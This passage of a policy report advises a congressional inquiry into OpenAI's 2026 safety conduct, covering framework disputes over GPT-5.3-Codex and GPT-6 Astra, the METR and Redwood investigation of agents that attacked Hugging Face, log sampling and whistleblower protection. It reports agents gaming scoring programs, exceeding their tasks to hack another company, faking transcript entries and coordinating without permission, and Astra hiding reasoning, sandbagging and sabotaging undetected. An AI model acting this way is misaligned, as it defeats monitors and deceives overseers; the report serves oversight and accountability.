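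Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It now relies more on regular risk reports, which METR has been reviewing. A committee should collect every dated version of each framework so that it can judge a lab's actions against the commitments in force at the time.

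### The February 2026 dispute

Casar's twenty-second question to OpenAI is about GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company released on February 5. He wrote that OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity but had not put in place some safeguards its framework prescribed, because it said the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

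The missing safeguards were protections against a misaligned model, such as monitors that can stop it from taking harmful actions. The framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment", so the dispute is mainly about how OpenAI used the model inside the company. Readers could take Casar's wording to mean that the rule was about public release.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports what OpenAI and the Midas Project, the campaign group that first accused it of breaking that law, told Fortune. The system card adds detail to OpenAI's account.

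| Point in dispute | The critics | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | Whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity | Only when the model also has long-range autonomy |
| How clear the wording was | Clear, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode | Ambiguous, as the company had "recently realized" |
| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | OpenAI can't prove that it didn't; an earlier, weaker model already led tests of autonomous work | Indirect tests and the judgement of its experts found that it didn't |
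| Which safeguards were in place | Apparently not the ones the rule required | Monitoring of internal use, but only after the event |

The framework's text favours the critics. Its list of safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating includes protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", come from the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI can point to another passage, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That passage would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating alone required these safeguards, but it would still matter for models rated High only in biology, so it doesn't rule out the critics' reading.

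*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, interpreted the rule much as the critics do but qualified its interpretation with "probably". That qualification is some evidence that the wording was unclear to a careful reader with no stake in the February release.

OpenAI's own reading still required it to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its case for this is weak. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published with the framework in April 2025, said that the company was working on evaluations for this ability, among others. Ten months later, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust ones and relied on substitutes such as a test of computer tasks. It also assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it yet, even though it had assumed that the model had High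 hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out.

The outside evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* supports OpenAI's position. It reports that the model completed none of the contractor's multi-stage hacking scenarios and consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent between stages. But according to the system card, CAISI saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's simulated attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy.

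OpenAI also admitted in the system card that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because it checked the model's work only afterwards. That admission could matter in an investigation. If the critics have read the rule correctly and the model's internal use was large-scale, OpenAI probably broke the rule.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework, reinterpreted it or in effect changed it depends mostly on what staff believed before February 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so there is no earlier case to show how the company applied the rule. These documents would help:

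| Document | Points to the rule being followed | Points to reinterpretation or change |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and comments from before April 2025 | The drafters meant the rule to depend on autonomy | They meant it to apply to every High cybersecurity rating |
| Safety Advisory Group's papers on GPT-5.3-Codex | The group considered the rule and made a finding on autonomy | The group first discussed autonomy after noticing that safeguards were missing |
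| Messages about the "ambiguous" wording | Staff raised it well before the launch, and someone with authority settled it | Staff raised it days before the launch or after outside criticism |
| Records of internal use | Only a few people used the model before release | Hundreds of staff or agents used it without the safeguards |
| Later versions and annual reviews | OpenAI applied the same reading to later models | OpenAI changed the rule without announcing it |

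The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Casar's question asks what OpenAI is doing to comply now, which invites a list of new measures. A committee could replace it with this:

> For every model you have rated or treated as High or Critical in cybersecurity, on what date did the Safety Advisory Group decide whether it had long-range autonomy, and on what evidence? When did more than 100 staff or agents first use it internally? Which safeguards against misalignment were working on that day? Please provide the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report.

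The answer would be especially useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. In July the model took part in an attack that lasted days without human direction, which is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that Sol lacked this ability, its substitute tests had failed. If it had decided that Sol had the ability, the framework required a report on misalignment safeguards, which the committee should ask to see.

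### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra raises a similar problem at the higher threshold. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first warning to the night of August 6, when the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described the revision of the framework as a future step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)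 reports that a large training run for future versions of Astra restarted on August 28. The company announced on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the rating, and that its new controls amounted to a Critical standard by then. But in February it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards, and a looser approach is hard to defend at the more dangerous threshold. The committee should ask for the written Critical standard, its approval date, and a list of the Astra work that continued between August 6 and that date.

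Senator Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI released Astra when it knew the model was better at evading oversight, weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other companies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes part of the premise. Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

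OpenAI argues that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

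The second result is the stronger evidence because the break-in test counted what the models did. In the coding simulation, if the monitors relied on reasoning traces, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it reveals less in them. Even so, a September 9 revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It adds that the results should be read alongside signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

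The framework doesn't forbid releasing a model that is harder to monitor, but if the model is rated High or Critical, the case for its safeguards must hold up against any ability to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered. Blumenthal asks for a justification, which OpenAI can give by repeating its published reasons. Astra's full Safeguards Report would show whether the advisory group tested those reasons before OpenAI's leaders approved the release.

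### What the board and its committee knew

Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in overseeing the investigation and the outside auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. OpenAI could truthfully answer "no" to the last question if the committee had never recommended anything, so an inquiry should ask for a list of every decision the committee reviewed in 2026 and what it did in each case.

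The inquiry should also ask for the papers the committee members received, because "the committee was informed" could describe a detailed briefing or one line in a long presentation. The most important papers would date from the weeks between the first signs in late May and the alert of July 19. If the committee heard nothing in that time, it could not have reviewed the decision to restart the tests, or asked the board to reverse it, while the incident was under way. The inquiry would then need to find out who decided not to tell the committee, or whether any rule required someone to tell it.

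The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced on September 9 that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit and would serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He can't give a first-hand account of what the committee did in July, but he could tell an inquiry whether the committee now receives good enough information to do its job.

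### Whether anyone objected

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. It also promises to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. An inquiry can ask how many concerns staff raised about each model, who reviewed them and what changed as a result. If there are no reports on record, staff may have had no objections or may have raised them in chats and meetings instead, so investigators should compare the records with staff messages from the days before each decision.

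The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn would be valuable witnesses. Their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their work there. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and had studied why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Mikita Balesni also took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

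The researchers write that staff could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account suggests that staff could have objected to the summer's decisions, so records of those objections may exist. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. A committee should get the memo and ask whether the conduct that led to the firings had previously been normal, as the researchers maintain.

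Another dispute is about who was doing the safety assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists. Organisation charts from June and September, with the names of those who wrote Astra's Capabilities Report, would largely settle the matter.

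### Competition and money

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. An inquiry should ask whether staff have ever proposed using this clause, since even a failed proposal would show how much competitive pressure they felt.

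Commercial pressure can also influence decisions without any clause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which gives a lab a reason to monitor fewer of them. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company should produce any document from before July that discusses the cost of wider monitoring.

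Executives rarely write down that they released a model early to please investors or keep up with a rival, so their motives are harder to prove than the dates of their decisions. The committee should find out when OpenAI first set September 3 as Astra's release date and compare this with the dates of the Critical rating, the final safety tests and the advisory group's recommendation. If OpenAI set the launch date first and never changed it, the safety review may have been a formality. But OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and earlier launch plans would show how long those delays were.

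The same request should cover presentations to investors and lenders. These would show whether the company had promised a release by a certain date, and whether it gave investors the same description of the risks that its staff gave the advisory group.

### Broken promises, weak rules and missing rules

A lab that releases or tests a dangerous model may have broken its own rule, followed a rule that was too weak, or had no rule to follow. Stricter enforcement will not help if the lab broke no rule, so an inquiry has to separate these cases, all of which critics tend to call broken promises.

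| Finding | Example from OpenAI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lab broke a promise | GPT-5.3-Codex, if a High cybersecurity rating alone triggered the safeguards | Enforcement, with penalties large enough to matter and someone outside the lab to check compliance |
| The lab followed a weak rule | GPT-5.3-Codex, if the rule depended on an ability OpenAI couldn't measure reliably | Minimum standards for what a framework must contain |
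| No rule applied | The July escape, which triggered no disclosure rule in California | A new legal duty |

The same event can therefore fall into either of the first two rows, depending on how one reads a single sentence. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to choose its own plan and be honest about it. If he is right, Congress should be worried even if OpenAI is found to have complied.

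Weak rules are often easy to recognise from their verbs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices meet California and EU law, provides that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which a company can hardly violate. OpenAI (2026) described a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation and said it included practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A committee should ask which of the two documents the company considers legally binding, because a promise that appears only in the other may be unenforceable.

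OpenAI's 2025 framework covers large-scale internal deployment, but it isn't clear whether hundreds of agents taking a test count as deployed. OpenAI now accepts that the law has a similar gap. It has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. If these safeguards appear only in a blog post, the company can drop them more easily than it could drop a rule in its framework.

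### Outside assessments

The best-known outside scores measure how much labs disclose and how good their policies look more than whether they keep specific promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, but a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored badly.

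The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 was harsher. A panel of experts graded eight companies on more than 30 indicators, using public information and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The index covers much more than whether companies keep their promises, including their plans for controlling far more powerful systems, so OpenAI's C+ is compatible with its 83%. Neither score would have shown whether OpenAI followed its cybersecurity rule two months later.

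METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came closer to an audit because METR could read unpublished material. The reviews contained written judgements rather than scores and covered only one company. A committee with subpoena power could do something similar for every lab. It could choose 20 specific commitments from each framework and record whether the lab kept each one, broke it, changed it beforehand, or worded it too vaguely to judge.

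## Taking testimony, checking records and protecting secrets

The most reliable order for a committee is to obtain documents first, then question the engineers and contractors who ran the tests, then safety leads and board members, and finally the chief executives, in public. Each stage supplies material for the next. For example, an engineer who has the logs at hand can explain a strange entry rather than try to remember a busy week from months earlier.

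### The order of interviews

The inquiry would question engineers before their managers because engineers know what the records leave out, such as what colleagues said when they noticed the agents' activity in late May. It would also question contractors at this stage. Irregular's staff worked on tests for several labs and have little reason to protect a lab that blames them for an open connection, though they have reasons to protect themselves.

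Once investigators know what information the company had, they can ask safety leads and board members whether it reached them. Without that knowledge, a committee can't tell whether a director who says "nobody told me" is describing a failure to pass information on or making an excuse.

Chief executives testify last because a committee usually gets only one or two long sessions with them. An executive who testifies early can truthfully say that the company is still reviewing the matter, and can learn from the questions how much the committee knows.

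Former employees are an exception. The safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn should talk to committee staff in the first weeks, because they can explain which records exist and what the company calls them. The chair should also set a date for the other interviews to begin with whatever records have arrived, because a company could otherwise stretch the first stage for months by sending them slowly.

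This order is slow and will frustrate members who want to question Sam Altman on television. A committee can hold an early public hearing on a proposed law, with outside experts as witnesses, and question the executives later.

The form of questioning should change along with the witness:

| | Public hearing | Transcribed interview | Deposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Members, usually for five minutes each | Mostly staff, for hours | Mostly staff, for hours |
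| Oath | If the committee chooses | Normally none | Always |
| Can the committee compel it? | Yes | No | Yes, if it has deposition power |
| Best use | Putting established facts to leaders | Engineers who are willing to help | Reluctant witnesses, or two whose accounts conflict |
| Main weakness | Speeches and rehearsed answers | The witness can negotiate the terms or leave | Witnesses become guarded |

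In any private session, staff should ask whom the witness's lawyer represents. A lawyer who works for the lab has a duty to the lab, and an engineer may hesitate to criticise a manager in front of that lawyer.

### The questioning of Nvidia's chief executive

Congress's investigation of Nvidia began with senior executives. Hendrix and Jackson listed a December 2 session with the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, between chief executive Jensen Huang's House interview on December 1 and his Senate hearing on December 3. Huang's two sessions went ahead as planned, but it is unclear whether Teter's did.

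The House committees called Huang's session a transcribed interview, but he spoke under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). A committee can therefore question a witness under oath in an informal interview if the witness agrees.

NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang's interview lasted nearly 12 hours and produced a 253-page transcript. He said "I do not recall" about once every five minutes. Lawmakers were frustrated afterwards (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026), and the chairmen complained about his "inability to recall basic facts".

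The count alone doesn't show that Huang was evasive, because an honest witness will also forget a good deal in 12 hours of questions. Committees usually check a witness's memory against documents. Someone who can't recall a meeting may remember it after seeing the minutes, and even if they don't, the committee has a record of it.

The chairmen had a reason to hurry, since they wanted Congress to pass export controls before the end of the year. Questioning Huang in private first also seems to have helped. According to NPR, members told the press that same evening much of what they had learned, and senators got similar information from Huang in public two days later. But the House committees didn't release the transcript until December 4, so viewers of the hearing couldn't compare his two accounts as they watched. An AI inquiry should leave weeks between the private and public sessions, and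 should question people in positions like Teter's before the chief executive.

A committee can also slant the record by choosing which excerpts to highlight and commenting on them. When the chairmen released the 253-page transcript, they highlighted six excerpts and added comments, including that one answer "shows no concern for human rights". They linked to the transcript in the same announcement, so readers can judge the comments for themselves. A committee that publishes excerpts should always include a link to the transcript.

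### What lets staff speak

Engineers will say more if the law protects their jobs. SB 53, California's disclosure law, has the most relevant protection. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

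The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed the agents' message board might fall outside it, and a contractor's staff probably would. The law lists "a federal authority" among the recipients but doesn't name Congress, and it is unclear whether the phrase includes a committee.

An older section of California's labour code protects employees who testify before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", but only if they reasonably believe they are revealing a breach of the law. An engineer who describes a reckless but lawful decision therefore has less protection than one who describes a minor violation, and much of what happened in 2026 may have been legal.

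The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. This mainly helps staff in the labs' European offices.

Federal law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud at public companies, but has had no general protection for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or serious dangers, and companies could not make them waive this protection. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced. Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats were still asking Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers voluntarily, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.

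Contracts have kept AI workers quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and OpenAI voided the terms, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

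A company without such clauses can still dismiss people for mishandling information. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, argued that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the allegation was "at best a pretext". OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing three safety researchers in 2026. A committee could work out who is right in each dispute, which outsiders can't do, but it would need OpenAI's records of how it treated other employees who had shared comparable information, especially those who hadn't criticised its safety work.

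Before the first interview, the committee should ask each lab to tell all current and former staff in writing that no agreement prevents them from talking to the committee. A lab's refusal would itself be useful information. Witnesses who are still nervous can ask for a friendly subpoena, which is a subpoena issued to someone already willing to testify.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

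The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face breach is by Wijk and colleagues. The three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. OpenAI didn't pay them, though it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the data.

They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted.

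They also couldn't run the deactivated research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model behaves when someone changes one fact about its surroundings.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, its plans to fix them and, as Casar later complained, everything before June 26 or after July 13.

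OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software service that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These are reasonable limits for a study of one attack, but not for a study of how the company handled the first signs of trouble.

#### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

The choice of transcripts mattered at least as much as the six days and the narrow scope, which Fortune (2026) reports drew much of the criticism. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and tried to trace those about the Hugging Face attack back to the agents that wrote them. At first they could trace only three of 15. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages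 and estimated that the transcript set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, ten days before publication, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. It had selected them with a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. The combined set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It showed that agents had successfully faked some entries in their own transcripts, which the investigators had not learned from the first two visits.

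Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. The investigators' report contains part of the answer. On August 3, they proposed a broader collection of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option and said collecting everything would take substantial additional time. It agreed to most of a revised request on August 14, after the investigators had shown how much was missing.

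#### What they concluded

The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. According to the investigators' report, this gave agents with those tasks a strong incentive to cheat by fooling the scoring program. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely about hiding from people. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

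In its August account, OpenAI blames four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is probably the most important evidence about the cause, but METR and Redwood could not check it because training was out of scope. OpenAI says in its technical report that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it is unclear whether those included the findings on training.

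#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, and some figures on the length of the transcripts. It made these cuts to protect intellectual property. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

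METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators write that they didn't want to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A committee with subpoena power doesn't need an invitation, so it can be blunter.

### Terms of access for an inquiry

OpenAI has since offered outsiders longer access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

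Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also finds that it falls short of the promise, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to.

Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and the limits of what it could do. An inquiry should copy that right, because without it, an evaluator who found nothing and one who wasn't allowed to look could publish very similar reports.

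| Matter | Terms in August | What an inquiry should require |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | From the first sign of trouble until the company had secured every affected system |
| Subjects | Seven agreed questions | Any relevant question, including safeguards, training and management decisions |
| Choice of records | OpenAI's selection at first, then a simple search | A complete list of runs, from which investigators draw their own sample |
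| Models | No access to the prototype | Preserved copies of every model involved, and supervised tests that investigators design |
| Time | Six days | Several months, with the right to return |
| Refusals | Described in the report where OpenAI agreed | A public list of every request the company refused, with its reason |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The company proposes cuts and the inquiry decides |

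Some tests will be too expensive to demand at the start. The Decoder reports that METR would like investigators to be able to study the effect of removing parts of a model's training data. This could provide strong evidence of what caused a behaviour, but it requires retraining the model. Investigators should first search the existing training records, which is much cheaper and may make the experiment unnecessary.

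### Sampling the logs

A lab's archive is far too large for people to read, so investigators have to know what a sample can tell them. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an incident, and investigators pick runs at random. Each run then has a 99.99% chance of being clean. The chance that a sample includes at least one incident is 1 minus the chance that every run in it is clean. For 30,000 runs this is:

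1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, investigators need to sample about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 10,000 would contain one incident on average, but has only a 63% chance of containing any. For other rates, dividing three by the rate gives roughly the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

If investigators check 30,000 random runs without error and find no incidents, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 contains one. But they can't conclude that there were none. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in September would contain about 48,000 incidents.

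The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they see. If they recognise only half, a run with an incident they would notice turns up once in 20,000 runs, so they need twice as many:

| Share of incidents that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 30,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 60,000 |
| 20% | 45% | 150,000 |
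| 5% | 14% | 600,000 |

The METR and Redwood investigators had to rely on AI reviewers, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers found 96 transcripts with faked entries but missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the faking.

Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this dependence could weaken the findings. An inquiry should use reviewers built on at least two companies' models, and people should read a random sample of the runs the reviewers marked as clean.

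AI review isn't cheap either. The investigators used about $300 of computing per transcript, and reviewing 30,000 runs at that price would cost $9 million. Most runs would cost far less to review, because these transcripts were exceptionally long and the investigators analysed them many times.

If the company chooses the runs, the arithmetic no longer applies, however large the sample. A set of 30,000 transcripts of office work would probably contain no break-ins, even if break-ins were common in hacking tests. Even an honest company can produce an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI had searched for known signs of an attack, so its first 285 transcripts were full of attacks but left out most of the activity. Nobody could have used them to calculate how often agents misbehave, or to show that nothing else had happened.

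Investigators should therefore ask for a list of all runs, compare it with records that staff had no reason to edit, such as bills for computing power, and draw a random sample of runs themselves. They should sample individual runs rather than whole days or batches, because an incident can involve hundreds of agents at once and none for the rest of the month.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the rarest events. At the rate Anthropic reported in September, investigators would need a random sample of about 360 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including an incident. They need a targeted search for such events. They can then randomly sample the runs that were cleared to check whether the search is missing anything common.

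### Handling secrets

Some of what an inquiry collects should stay secret, at least for a while. Publishing an unfixed software flaw or a working password could help an attacker. That risk ends once the company has fixed the flaw and changed the password, so every security redaction should have an expiry date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. The delay is fair when the finding is a security flaw, but not when it would only embarrass the company.

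Companies can usually reveal more than they first suggest. Hugging Face was more open about technical details than OpenAI, whose models had attacked it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that Hugging Face's report includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's longer report has no code.

Trade secrets can stay valuable for years, and outsiders find it hard to judge when a company is exaggerating their value. The passages OpenAI removed from the METR and Redwood report included the investigators' method for estimating how long certain interruptions to the agents' runs had lasted. A competitor might conceivably learn something from that method. A committee could read the private version and decide for itself whether the removal was justified. It should also request the drafts and OpenAI's comments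 on them, which would show what the company wanted to change.

Personal data is easier to handle because investigators seldom need it. Transcripts can include customers' messages, information that agents stole, and the names of junior staff who might face harassment. The committee can replace names with codes and store the key separately.

Congress has four main ways to use confidential material, and both sides can abuse each of them:

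| Method | Suitable for | How a company can abuse it | How a committee can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed session | Unfixed flaws and personal matters | Call everything sensitive, so that the public hears nothing | Leak the damaging parts and keep the rest secret |
| Secure reading room | Training methods, private risk reports and logs | Supply incomplete files, ban notes or restrict the hours | Pass commercial secrets to a rival or an investor |
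| Redacted report | Findings the public should see | Remove embarrassing passages as trade secrets | Remove evidence in the company's favour |
| Technical staff on loan | Logs and tests that committee staff can't interpret | Offer its own allies, or hire the experts afterwards | Choose experts who already agree with the chair |

Testimony given in a closed session can become public within hours. On the evening of Huang's interview, the Associated Press reported what he had told lawmakers about a personal relationship. A committee that wants engineers to speak freely about unfixed flaws should limit attendance and agree beforehand on who may talk to the press. It should also set a date for members of both parties to decide together what to release.

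A traditional reading room, with paper files and no electronic devices, would be almost useless for agent logs. Many of the transcripts in the METR and Redwood investigation ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the investigators needed special permission to analyse them fast enough. The room therefore needs computers and AI tools. If the lab under investigation supplies the tools, its own model will help to assess the lab's conduct. If a rival supplies them, the lab will object to sharing its secrets with a competitor. An open-weight model running on the committee's own machines avoids both problems, though it may miss more.

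If the committee publishes a redacted report, it should keep the full text and mark each cut with its length and the type of secret involved. It should also be careful about calling a document "complete". The House chairmen described Huang's transcript that way, but NPR linked to a copy labelled as redacted. If the company and the committee disagree about a cut, a retired judge or someone else both sides accept could read the passage and recommend a decision.

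Technical experts could come from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or from the national laboratories. CAISI's staff know the models best, but they work for an administration that has its own agreements with the AI labs. OpenAI's rules for its new assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and an inquiry needs rules on both for its own experts. They should disclose any shares or job offers before they see any documents, and agree to wait at least a year after investigating a lab before working for it. The senior member of the minority party should choose some of the experts.

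## What the findings could change, and the case against an inquiry

Obtaining a lab's secrets is worthwhile only if the findings could change a decision, and the most immediate decisions are about legislation. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. The table covers four that bear directly on frontier labs, and a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30.

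| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power | Status in early December 2026 | Disputed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam (D) | Compulsory audits; the Commerce Department can suspend a model | In House committees since July | Whether voluntary access for evaluators is good enough |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Introduced in the House in July | Whether anyone knew enough to stop the agents in time |
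| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Whether tests reveal what later goes wrong |
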